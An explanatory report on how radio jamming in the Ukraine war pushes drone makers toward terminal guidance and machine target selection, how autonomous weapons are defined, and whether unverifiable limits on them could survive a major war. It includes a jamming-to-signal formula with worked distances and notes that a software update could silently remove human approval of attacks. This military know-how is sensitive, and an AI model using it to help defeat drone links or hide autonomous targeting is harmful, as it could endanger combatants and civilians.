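# Jamming, drone autonomy in Ukraine, and whether limits on autonomous weapons would survive a major war

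## Drone control links, degrees of autonomy and limits that cannot be checked

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats, lawyers and soldiers have argued for more than a decade about whether states should limit such weapons, mostly without evidence from a large war until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In that war, both armies came to rely on small drones that pilots fly by radio, and both learned to jam the radio signals. Engineers on each side responded by moving parts of the pilot's job into software on the drone. By 2026, observers were reporting drones that also select their own targets.

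### How a pilot flies an attack drone

The main drone of the war is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a cheap quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and has propellers roughly seven to ten inches across. The pilot steers it into the target using live video from its camera. This requires a control link, normally by radio, that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back. Jamming means transmitting noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. It is a branch of electronic warfare, which is the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's electronics, and the defence against this. A jammer can cut off the video, the commands or both. Most drones that lose their link fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

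CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single FPV strike, among them the pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The person who approves an attack and the person who flies the drone are therefore often different people already. A rule that a person must approve each attack (a "human in the loop") does not require anyone to fly the drone all the way to the target.

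### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: navigating to the area, finding objects there, identifying them, choosing which one to attack, steering into it and striking. With a hand-flown FPV drone, people do all six. Software can take over any of them, and engineers don't have to automate them in order.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, found that around the end of 2024 Ukrainian companies were developing separate modules for target recognition, navigation and the last approach to the target. Each module is a compact chip with software on it, sometimes with its own camera. The same kind of module fits a small FPV drone, a long-range strike drone or a gun turret on a ground robot. Similarly, a change of payload turns one FPV airframe into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay.

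Two combinations matter most for what follows. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. In machine target selection, the drone's software decides which object or person to attack, and no person confirms the choice. A typical division of labour looks like this:

| Step | Hand-flown drone | Terminal guidance | Machine target selection |
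|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to the area | Pilot | Pilot | Software or pilot |
| Find objects | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software |
| Identify them | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes with software | Software |
| Choose the target | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Software |
| Steer the last stretch | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software |

The fourth row is the one that counts. Imagine a drone that flies itself to a road, spots a vehicle, labels it a tank, draws a box around it on the pilot's screen and waits for a button press. Software has done nearly everything, and a person has still chosen the target. Remove the wait and the same drone performs machine target selection, with no other part of it changed. (How much thought goes into the button press is a separate matter. A tired pilot who accepts every box satisfies the rule too.)

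*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats "last mile targeting", for systems with limited autonomy or a lost connection, as a different problem from controlling systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. It argues more generally that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Much public argument about "AI drones" in Ukraine does not distinguish last mile targeting from autonomy throughout an engagement.

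### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most influential official definition of an autonomous weapon is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To "engage" is to attack, and "target selection" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A system that can attack without approval still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and call off the attack. An operator who can only veto an attack has less control than one who must approve it, so specialists describe the first as "on" the loop and the second as "in" it.

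The directive's other category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, decide when to fire and home in by terminal guidance, so long as the operator decides what to attack. Software may therefore do every task in the table except the fourth. A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. A weapon ordered to attack any tank of a given type in the area would therefore count as autonomous.

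The directive requires the department to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although people often think it does. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, and the directive does not cover mines.

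On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the text and requiring yearly reviews afterwards. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, objected to the short timetable, asked what analysis lay behind it, and warned of friendly fire and civilian harm if the revision weakened the safeguards. The 90 days ended in early September, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated 3 November, still gives the January 2023 wording as the department's definition.

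Definitions of autonomous weapons are disputed largely because the definition chosen would determine who has to give up weapons. Lundgren and Wood call the American definition the "standard view" and note that it covers radar-homing missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. A ban that used this definition without exceptions would cover weapons that armies have owned for decades, such as the Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys radar transmitters and dates from the early 1990s.

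At the other extreme, some definitions are so demanding that hardly any system meets them. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry wrote the definition so that it could make this statement. The ministry has since loosened its definition, but it is still stricter than the American one.

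Sources also disagree about where to look for the decision to kill. CSIS wants the American definition to cover the software that assigns targets across a whole force, because the decision may soon be made there and not in the drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article from a law and policy journal, would keep the existing categories and tighten them. Its best example is a swarm that a brigade launches against a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether a person has still chosen the targets if the swarm then hunts for the tanks one by one.

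The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reported in March 2026 that there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Later that year, according to Lundgren and Wood, the UN expert group on these weapons agreed on a definition that largely follows the American one but adds that the weapon can attack in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think even this is too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground.

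Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomous" when CSIS carried out its interviews, and Ukrainian sources often used the word for any unmanned vehicle or for one with some automatic functions. Reports from the front therefore need careful reading. The 2026 CSIS brief is itself inconsistent. It states in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. For the war in Ukraine, the useful test is usually just whether a person chose the specific target.

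### Why nobody can easily check

Arms agreements broadly limit either possession or use. If an agreement forbids a state to have a weapon, inspectors can look for the weapon, count it and watch its destruction. If it only limits use, the state may keep the weapon but not use it in certain ways, so there may be nothing to count, and other states have to judge compliance from what happens in the field.

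A ban on autonomous drones would work mostly as a limit on use rather than possession, because the forbidden weapon and the permitted one can be the same object. Terminal guidance needs a camera, a chip and software that recognises or tracks shapes, and machine target selection can run on the same parts. Negotiators could ban the parts, but that would also ban terminal guidance, which is one of the main answers to jamming.

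Each side in Ukraine captures the other's drones and can examine the hardware. CSIS found that an adversary can copy a design within weeks. The software is better protected because Ukrainian developers encrypt it to stop the Russians from working out how it functions. The encryption slows copying and would also slow an inspector. Inspection by consent would avoid this problem, but a country at war would have to show outsiders the code that it believes gives it an advantage over the enemy.

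Even if inspectors could examine a weapon's software, they would learn only what it did on the day they looked. Developers in Ukraine favour small models that they can retrain and replace quickly as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, and one of these updates could also remove the need to wait for human approval. Good safety practice makes such a change easier. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed, so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in time.

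That leaves the attack itself, which is poor evidence of whether a person approved it. Any record of that approval is in the files of the side whose conduct is in question. An enemy listening for radio signals might notice that a drone struck with no working link, but this can also happen when a pilot locks a drone on to a target and terminal guidance completes the attack. A dispute over autonomy followed a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, which described the possible use in Libya of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. According to Just Security, the manufacturer disputes this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

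Sometimes the limit on a weapon's autonomy depends almost entirely on how its owner chooses to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to execute a whole mission while an operator supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on each attack. An outsider watching an Altius strike could not tell whether the operator had approved it or only supervised. Nobody was trying to inspect the Altius, so this is only indirect evidence about verification, but it shows that a weapon's classification can depend on settings and procedure.

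A government's own public also has little ability to check whether limits are being followed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that, after the Pentagon published its revised directive in 2023, its officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. People outside the department therefore could not tell whether it was applying the published rule.

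Violations can still be detected, because prisoners talk, companies boast about their products, encryption fails, and a long run of strikes may show a pattern that one strike does not. But a rule about who chooses the target is an unverifiable limit, meaning that other states cannot reliably confirm that it is being followed, because whether a person or the drone chooses depends on software and on how soldiers use it.

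### Two meanings of military necessity

Anyone who doubts that such a limit would last in wartime will eventually appeal to military necessity. In its legal sense, the term refers to what the law of war permits for a legitimate military purpose. Some rules contain an explicit exception for it. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for instance, forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Other rules, such as the ban on killing prisoners, have no exception, and a commander cannot plead necessity for breaking them, because the states that made these rules already took the needs of war into account.

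In everyday use, military necessity is the claim that a rule must yield because following it would mean losing the fight. A lawyer can reject that claim as a defence and still expect armies to act on it. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 fits this everyday sense of necessity. In cases of "urgent military need", senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the special reviews for autonomous weapons. The department can then lawfully drop its own safeguard when it takes too long, though the law of war still binds whoever uses the weapon.

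If a rule requires a person's approval in the last seconds of an attack and jamming has cut the link, the drone has to break off, and the side that obeys the rule loses the attack. Such losses are part of the fighting power a side gives up by keeping a limit. Terminal guidance reduces them, since a person can choose the target before the link fails and the drone then steers itself to it, but it cannot help where the pilot never gets a picture to choose from.

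Would a limit on weapon autonomy survive a high-intensity war if neither side could check that the other was keeping it, and keeping it reduced a side's fighting power? And how much can we learn about this from Ukraine, where jamming has made it a disadvantage to rely on decisions that people make over a radio link?

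## Three views on whether limits on autonomy would survive a major war

Some people expect limits on weapon autonomy to collapse once following them becomes a disadvantage in a major war. Others think such limits could hold under the right conditions. A third view is that it is unfair to expect a country fighting for its survival to keep a limit that its attacker can secretly ignore. Someone could hold this view along with either prediction.

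### Limits will give way

Discussions of this question usually start with the submarine. Under the older custom of naval war, a warship that sank an enemy vessel had to pick up the survivors. A submarine had no room for them and was itself easy to sink while it tried. John Emery, writing for E-International Relations in 2020, describes how the rule stayed in force for surface ships but could not be kept for submarines. Herbert Lin (2017), a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, applies the example to AI. He argues that states ignored humanitarian motives when keeping the restrictions "compromised combat effectiveness", and that it is "not unimaginable" that the laws of war might be ignored in the same way once AI-enabled weapons are everywhere. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, also uses the comparison.

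Limits on autonomy can break down without anyone becoming crueller, because a new technology can make the same rule harder to follow. Jamming does this to a rule that a person must approve every attack.

Governments are more tempted to break a limit on autonomy because violations are easy to hide. A submarine that torpedoed a liner without warning left a wreck, witnesses and a diplomatic crisis, but a drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one that didn't, so a government can break the rule with few consequences. Michael Newton (2015), in *Back to the Future*, argues that total bans have never fully worked on their own, partly because some actors can always gain a disproportionate advantage by ignoring them. His example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, after which he sees only a "minimal decline" in their use. But the announcement he cites also says that deaths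 from landmines had fallen to their lowest level since tracking began in 1999, so a ban that some states ignore may still be worth having.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, puts the prediction more bluntly than Lin. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026. He adds that international humanitarian law will always clash with this to some extent. He also calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He argues that everyone is happy if the operator agrees with the machine and it is right, but that nothing changes if the operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

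If Hoskins is right about this pressure, a limit can fail even when everyone obeys it, because a person still presses the button but no longer makes the decision. Emery cites supporting research, which found that people tend to trust automated systems even when shown evidence of a malfunction, that both experts and novices do this, and that training does not prevent it.

The same UNITED24 Media article contains some evidence against Hoskins's first claim. Ukraine faces an existential threat, yet its Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It is hard to tell how much these rules constrain anyone. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and relays a drone maker's account of a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which drones with no link to an operator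 killed Russian soldiers. Still, a government willing to use any means would have had little reason to write the prohibition.

Maksym Savanevskyi thinks it is too late to stop the development of drone autonomy, as the title of his October 2026 interview with LB.ua suggests: *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development"). He is director of communications at The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules and the drones that carry them. Promoting this technology is his job, and his employer would probably lose business under strict limits. He may still be right, but the title is about development, while the prediction that limits will give way is about use. Countries do not always use weapons they could make. Very few use poison gas, for example, although any country with a chemical industry could make it.

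In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), his company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, compares AI to fire and steel and says that in the end a human decides how to use the tool. That view fits quite well with a limit on use. The head of the company's test team insists that humans select the targets for its drones.

Some people who expect limits to fail fear that outcome. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, called autonomous drones the "plague of the third millennium" in September 2026. According to 24 Канал's *Людство втрачає контроль* ("Humanity is losing control"), he also said that rival powers cannot agree even to slow the development of AI. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

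In 2019, before the invasion, Michael Klare noted in the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that the United States, Russia and other powers were speeding up work on autonomous weapons, each claiming it had to do so to keep its adversaries from getting ahead.

### Limits can hold under the right conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that states sometimes give up weapons that work, and they use poison gas as an example. The threat of gas alone forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slow them down, narrow their view and spoil their aim, yet most states have refrained from using it. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts from antiquity to the present to restrict weapons and asked why some lasted. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did, even if some states cheated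 or the restraint eventually ended.

They answer that states have to want the limit and that it has to be workable. Whether states want it depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills civilians indiscriminately, might set off a crisis or an arms race, or upsets the social order. Military value counts for most. Nuclear weapons are worse than chemical ones by any humane measure, but nuclear disarmament has failed because they are so effective.

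States give up a cruel weapon more easily when another does the same job. X-rays don't show glass left in the body by a bullet, so surgeons struggle to remove it, but such bullets disable soldiers no better than ordinary ones, so states lose little by banning them. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and again in 1139, but the crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and by the end of the twelfth century it was widely used.

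Machine target selection is hard to weigh in this way. Its military value rises wherever jamming is heavy, but its horribleness is harder to judge, because a victim's injuries are the same whether a person or a drone chose the target. The horror has to come from the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill, or from the machine's mistakes.

States must also still want the limit once fighting starts, and for this Scharre and Lamberth rely on reciprocity, in which each side keeps the rule because the other does. They write that "it is not international opprobrium that restrains militaries in the heat of war" but the fear of reprisal. One of their examples is the German sawback bayonet of the First World War, whose serrated edge was meant for sawing wood but reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they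 caught with one.

A workable limit starts with a clear rule, such as "no gas" or a ban on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have mostly done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, which is how states tried to limit bombers and submarines. The drafters of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions kept the main rule simple by putting complicated exemptions in the definitions. A limit on autonomy would be harder to make clear. "A person must choose the target" is short, but it allows drones only in some circumstances, and states still argue about what counts as choosing.

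States also have to be able to comply with limits. They initially restrained their use of submarines and bombers, but that restraint broke down when practical difficulties appeared in war. A rule that requires human approval over a radio link could break down in the same way when the link is jammed, even if the government that signed it intended to comply.

States also need some way of seeing whether others comply, though not necessarily through inspectors. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, had no provision for verification, perhaps because its drafters assumed that states could watch each other's shipyards. Software is much easier to hide. Scharre and Lamberth consider several ways round the problem, including inspections, control of computer chips and rules about a weapon's visible behaviour. They also suggest limits on physical features that outsiders can see.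 States worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they run. Outsiders could check such a ban much more easily, but in Ukraine it would mean giving up the FPV drone, on which both armies depend. Limits often become easier to check when they cover more weapons, but then states have to give up more to keep them.

The number of states matters as well. Two superpowers could negotiate complicated treaties during the Cold War, and it helped that these covered weapons in peacetime. A treaty on a technology that many countries can buy or build needs many more signatures. Japan after 1603 is about as favourable a case for restraint as history offers, because a single government had won the civil wars. It put the gunsmiths on salary and ordered almost no guns, and firearms practically disappeared from Japanese warfare for some 250 years without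 any formal ban. This restraint was safe only until a well-armed outsider came. When Commodore Perry arrived from the United States in 1853 with 64-pound guns, Japan's coastal cannon were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

The two remaining conditions are precedent and time. A successful ban makes the next one easier, as the landmine treaty of 1997 probably did for the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. Time can strengthen or weaken a ban, because a weapon may become more repugnant or more useful. Flaws in the drafting may also emerge. In 1899 states banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans on new weapons work better when they address a weapon's intended use and leave out technical details that may change. They add that giving up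 a weapon is easier before an army depends on it.

They published this in October 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion. That early period has passed for terminal guidance in Ukraine and may be passing for machine target selection.

A limit on machine target selection therefore does poorly on several of these conditions in a war with heavy jamming, especially military value, ability to comply and verification. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach but some narrower limits may be possible. Their scheme explains past outcomes better than it predicts new ones. It ranks military value first but gives the other conditions no weights, so any rule's failure can be attributed afterward to a condition it didn't meet.

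Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want binding law. Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a preemptive ban on weapons that would select and attack targets without "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its later report raised moral and legal concerns, as well as concerns about accountability, technical failure and international security. Mary Ellen O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* links the campaign to natural law, a tradition that joins legal and moral teaching. If the case for a ban is moral in this way, evidence that armies would break the ban doesn't refute it, just as murders don't refute the case for outlawing murder.

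The legal argument is that existing law has a gap. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that international law governs human decisions and fits badly when a machine-learning system, whose workings people often cannot inspect, picks the target. He wants rules that cover more than what an individual human intended. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that "there's a need, clearly, for clarity". Scharre and Lamberth, who study past arms control, also include clarity among their conditions.

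They agree less about treaties. Scharre and Lamberth found that whether an agreement is legally binding has "little to no bearing on its success". States broke binding treaties in both world wars, and they have kept informal, even unspoken, understandings. A supporter of binding rules can reply that a formal text is still a good way for states to agree on what the limits are, which Scharre and Lamberth accept. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

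People who share Lin's low opinion of wartime compliance can still favour a treaty. *Killer Instinct*, a note in the Texas Law Review, cites states' record of not complying with humanitarian law and concludes that a treaty on autonomous weapons should be based on disarmament rather than on that law. Such a treaty would not rely on good conduct in battle, but one difficulty is that a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be physically identical.

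Emery would prefer a ban in advance but doubts that key states want one. He still finds hope in the fact that states have often restrained a weapon only after using it. A limit that fails in one war may therefore return in a stronger form. By his account, this took two world wars for submarines. Nobody has since fought a submarine campaign against merchant shipping on that scale, so the later restraint has had little testing.

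### A limit the attacker can ignore

One argument against Ukraine keeping a limit on autonomy is that Russia could drop it without anyone knowing. Suppose two armies have each promised not to let drones choose their own targets. Each launches 100 drones a day, and jamming cuts the link to 30 of them before the pilot has picked a target. The army that keeps its promise can make up to 70 attacks a day, while the army that has secretly changed its software can still make up to 100.

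Normally, a state would stop complying with an arms agreement once it found that its enemy was cheating. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas on the condition that it would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. This safeguard works for gas because soldiers notice a gas attack. If the breach is a change to a weapon's software, the side still complying may never learn of it, or may suspect it but have no evidence to show its allies.

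On this argument, a limit that cannot be verified binds only the government that tries to keep it, whether out of conscience or because it has to worry about journalists, courts and foreign donors. That puts it at a disadvantage, and in a war of aggression it may well be the side that was attacked. The argument is strongest if breaches stay hidden for long periods and weaker if they usually come to light within months.

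Ukrainian officials seem to assume this position more than they argue for it. Komersant Ukrainian's *Fedorov* (2025) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, named "full autonomy" as the eventual goal in July 2025 and said that AI would let operators leave the front line. As defence minister, he has since described the next step as cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. Both times he described what Ukraine wants to build and did not argue against a treaty.

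*Щит має бути дешевшим за меч* ("The shield must be cheaper than the sword"), an essay in the Kyiv weekly ZN.ua, comes closer to an argument. It contrasts the officials in Kyiv drafting an AI law on European lines with the Ukrainian AI already flying over the Moscow region, and calls them two worlds that do not communicate. The essay argues that European rules are insufficient for a country at war, but it does not reject rules altogether, and it discusses which ones a Ukrainian law should contain.

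Azhnyuk supplies a reason why the smaller side might need autonomy more. He told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a fully autonomous drone would be "like a grenade", which any soldier with basic skills could use under intense electronic warfare. A country short of trained pilots would gain a lot from that. (Azhnyuk sells the technology, and a larger country could hand out the same grenades.)

An exception has some support in international law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but said it could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The opinion was about nuclear weapons, however, and did not recognize a general right to disregard the law of war in such circumstances.

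The main reply is that the law of war was written for desperate states too. Lawyers separate whether a state may fight from how it may fight, so a state under attack may defend itself but gains no extra rights over methods. Newton traces the principle through the Hague Regulations of 1907, which state that the right to adopt means of injuring the enemy "is not unlimited", and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which applies the same words to "any armed conflict". Neither text makes an exception for the victim of aggression. Such an exception would soon cover everybody, because almost every government at war says it is defending itself, as Russia did in 2022.

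Newton also cites the *Shimoda* case, in which a Tokyo court held the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki unlawful. The court rejected the argument that the bombings were justified because they had shortened the war and saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

This reply shows that Ukraine must obey existing law, but not that it should accept a new limit on autonomy, because "not unlimited" doesn't specify what the limits are. A Ukrainian official could accept all of the 1977 protocol and still refuse to sign a treaty that Russia could break in secret.

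The strength of the complaint about unequal burdens depends largely on whom the limit protects. LB.ua reported that a Russian drone killed three people when it struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had chosen the target itself. A limit that mainly protects people like these resembles the duty to spare civilians, which a state owes them whatever the enemy does. The complaint is much harder to answer if the limit mainly spares enemy soldiers.

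### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **Did jamming leave any remedy but autonomy?** If armies can keep the pilot connected by other means, the cost of compliance falls, and the comparison with a submarine that had no room for survivors becomes weaker.
2. **Does terminal guidance lead on to machine target selection?** An army might have good reasons to stop at the first. If it doesn't stop, a limit that permits terminal guidance may only delay what it forbids.
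3. **What became of comparable rules in earlier wars?** Lin relies on the submarine. Scharre and Lamberth point to gas and other weapons that most states left alone, and it matters which of these weapons machine target selection resembles.
4. **Can restraint last unseen?** Fear of reprisal needs an enemy who notices the breach. Unless states also have reasons of their own to hold back, the complaint that only the scrupulous comply is probably correct.
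5. **Is there a limit that war presses on less?** A rule about where drones may hunt, or about what they may hunt there, might survive jamming better than a rule that a person must approve every attack.

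## How jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, and the remedies that keep the pilot

A rule that a person must choose every target does little to hinder an army if its pilots can stay connected to their drones. Jamming makes it hard to stay connected, but it affects some parts of a flight much more than others, and armies have found several ways around it that leave the pilot in charge.

### Why the link fails near the target

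A control link consists of two radio links, one carrying commands to a receiver on the drone and the other carrying video to a receiver beside the pilot. A jammer has to drown out the signal at the receiver, so its noise must reach the drone to block commands and the pilot's antenna to block video. That antenna may be several kilometres behind the front.

The pilot needs both links, and even short gaps matter. FPV pilots need a connection with extremely little delay, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in half a second.

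Whether jamming works depends mostly on how strong the jammer is at the receiver compared with the signal it is trying to drown out. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. In open space, if the antennas are equal and the jammer transmits on the same band of frequencies as the link, then:

jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (distance to transmitter / distance to jammer)²

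Suppose a pilot with a 1-watt transmitter is 8 km from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer beside the target is 500 metres from the drone. The jammer is ten times as powerful and 16 times as close, so its signal at the drone is 10 × 16², or 2,560, times as strong as the pilot's. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels, a scale on which every factor of ten adds 10, so 2,560 is about 34 decibels.

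The ratio is much lower earlier in the flight. The table follows the same drone as it flies straight from the pilot towards the jammer, assuming that the drone also transmits its video at 1 watt.

| Distance from pilot | Distance from jammer | Ratio for commands | Ratio for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 6.5 km | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4.25 km | 4.25 km | 10 | 2.5 |
| 6.5 km | 2 km | 106 | 5.8 |
| 8 km | 0.5 km | 2,560 | 8.9 |

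The command link gets worse quickly at the end because the drone is moving away from the pilot and towards the jammer. The video gets worse more slowly because the jammer stays 8.5 km from the pilot's antenna and only the drone's signal fades. Both links are at their worst just before impact, when the pilot most needs them.

A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily end the flight, since a good digital radio can recover a signal from much stronger noise. In this example, a command link that could tolerate a jammer 100 times as strong as the signal would last until the drone was about 2 km from the jammer, and one that could tolerate 1,000 times would last until about 800 metres. A pilot could get the same improvement by transmitting with 10 watts instead of 1, but a stronger transmitter is easier for the enemy to find.

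On a real battlefield, hills, trees and buildings can also block the pilot's signal. The radio signals that FPV drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so a drone that dives at a vehicle or a trench can drop out of the pilot's line of sight in the last seconds. The pilot may then lose the picture even with no jammer in the area. If there is a jammer beside the target, it still has a clear line to the drone.

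Some jammers, however, are placed away from the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company who complained in summer 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. If the link fails this early, the pilot may have no target to choose.

Drones use another receiver for satellite navigation, and armies attack it separately. Signals from GPS or its Russian equivalent, GLONASS, come from satellites about 20,000 km away and arrive so faint that a modest jammer can drown them out. An enemy can also "spoof" them by sending false signals that make the drone miscalculate its position. An FPV pilot who steers by camera can manage without satellite navigation. This is harder for a long-range drone with no pilot watching, or a scout that has to report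 a target's coordinates. Ling (2024), in *The Invisible Russia-Ukraine Battlefield*, reports that Ukraine had spoofed Russia's long-range Shahed drones and sent more than 100 of them back into Russia.

### How jamming grew

Russia began the full-scale invasion with large jamming vehicles designed for a war against NATO. Ling describes an armoured vehicle that jammed radios at the front, a truck about 15 miles back that jammed mobile phones, and a system the size of a fire engine that could disrupt aerial sensors from about 180 miles away. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, called Russian electronic warfare a "no-show" in the first months. The vehicles were too few and too slow to counter fast-moving defenders with off-the-shelf drones.

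This changed when Russia concentrated its forces in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, in spring 2022. According to Zabrodskyi et al., in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, which RUSI published that November, Russia set up as many as ten jamming complexes for every 20 km of front. The complexes disrupted navigation, located Ukrainian transmitters for Russian artillery to target, and attacked drones electronically. Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022, the period the study covers. On average, a quadcopter survived about three flights and a fixed-wing drone about six.

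By spring 2023 Russia had spread its large systems more thinly, to about one per 10 km of front, and usually kept them some 7 km behind the line. But it had also issued small counter-drone systems to its infantry, and Ukrainian forces estimated that every platoon had at least one. These figures come from Watling and Reynolds's *Meatgrinder*, a RUSI report from May 2023. The small systems mattered because, by the formula, a 10-watt jammer 500 metres from a drone is as effective as one of nearly 2,000 watts 7 km away.

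Ukrainian production grew similarly. The manufacturer Kvertus told Ling that it had made tens of devices in 2022 and hundreds in 2023, and was making thousands by March 2024. It had started the war with one product, a shoulder-mounted anti-drone gun, and by then had 15, including backpack jammers and fixed jammers for radio towers. Watling found that by August 2025 armies had largely replaced the big dedicated vehicles with scattered antennas and power units whose parts soldiers could swap quickly.

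Jamming also interferes with the drones and radios of the side that does it. According to Watling and Reynolds, Russian crews in 2023 had little interest in coordinating with other units and attacked Ukrainian systems for as long as they were deployed. The Ukrainian units that Watling studied in 2025 planned their jamming more carefully, sometimes platoon by platoon. They jammed heavily to protect troops assaulting a position, which made their own FPV drones hard to use, so they relied more on unguided artillery until the assault was over. An army that depends on drones therefore can't jam everywhere all the time, and enemy pilots can use the gaps.

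Piloted drones remained a threat despite jamming. In February 2026, Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* quoted a Ukrainian tank commander, whose own tank stayed hidden under netting, as saying that armoured vehicles would not enter an open field because FPV drones would hit them repeatedly.

### What the loss figures measure

In *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds wrote that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing to" a Ukrainian loss rate of approximately 10,000 drones a month, citing three interviews. The figure therefore covers drones lost for any reason, and the sentence concerns satellite navigation rather than the control link. Journalists and analysts have often changed this to a claim that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month to Russian jamming. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* similarly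 said that Russian electronic warfare and counter-drone weapons were downing 10,000 drones each month.

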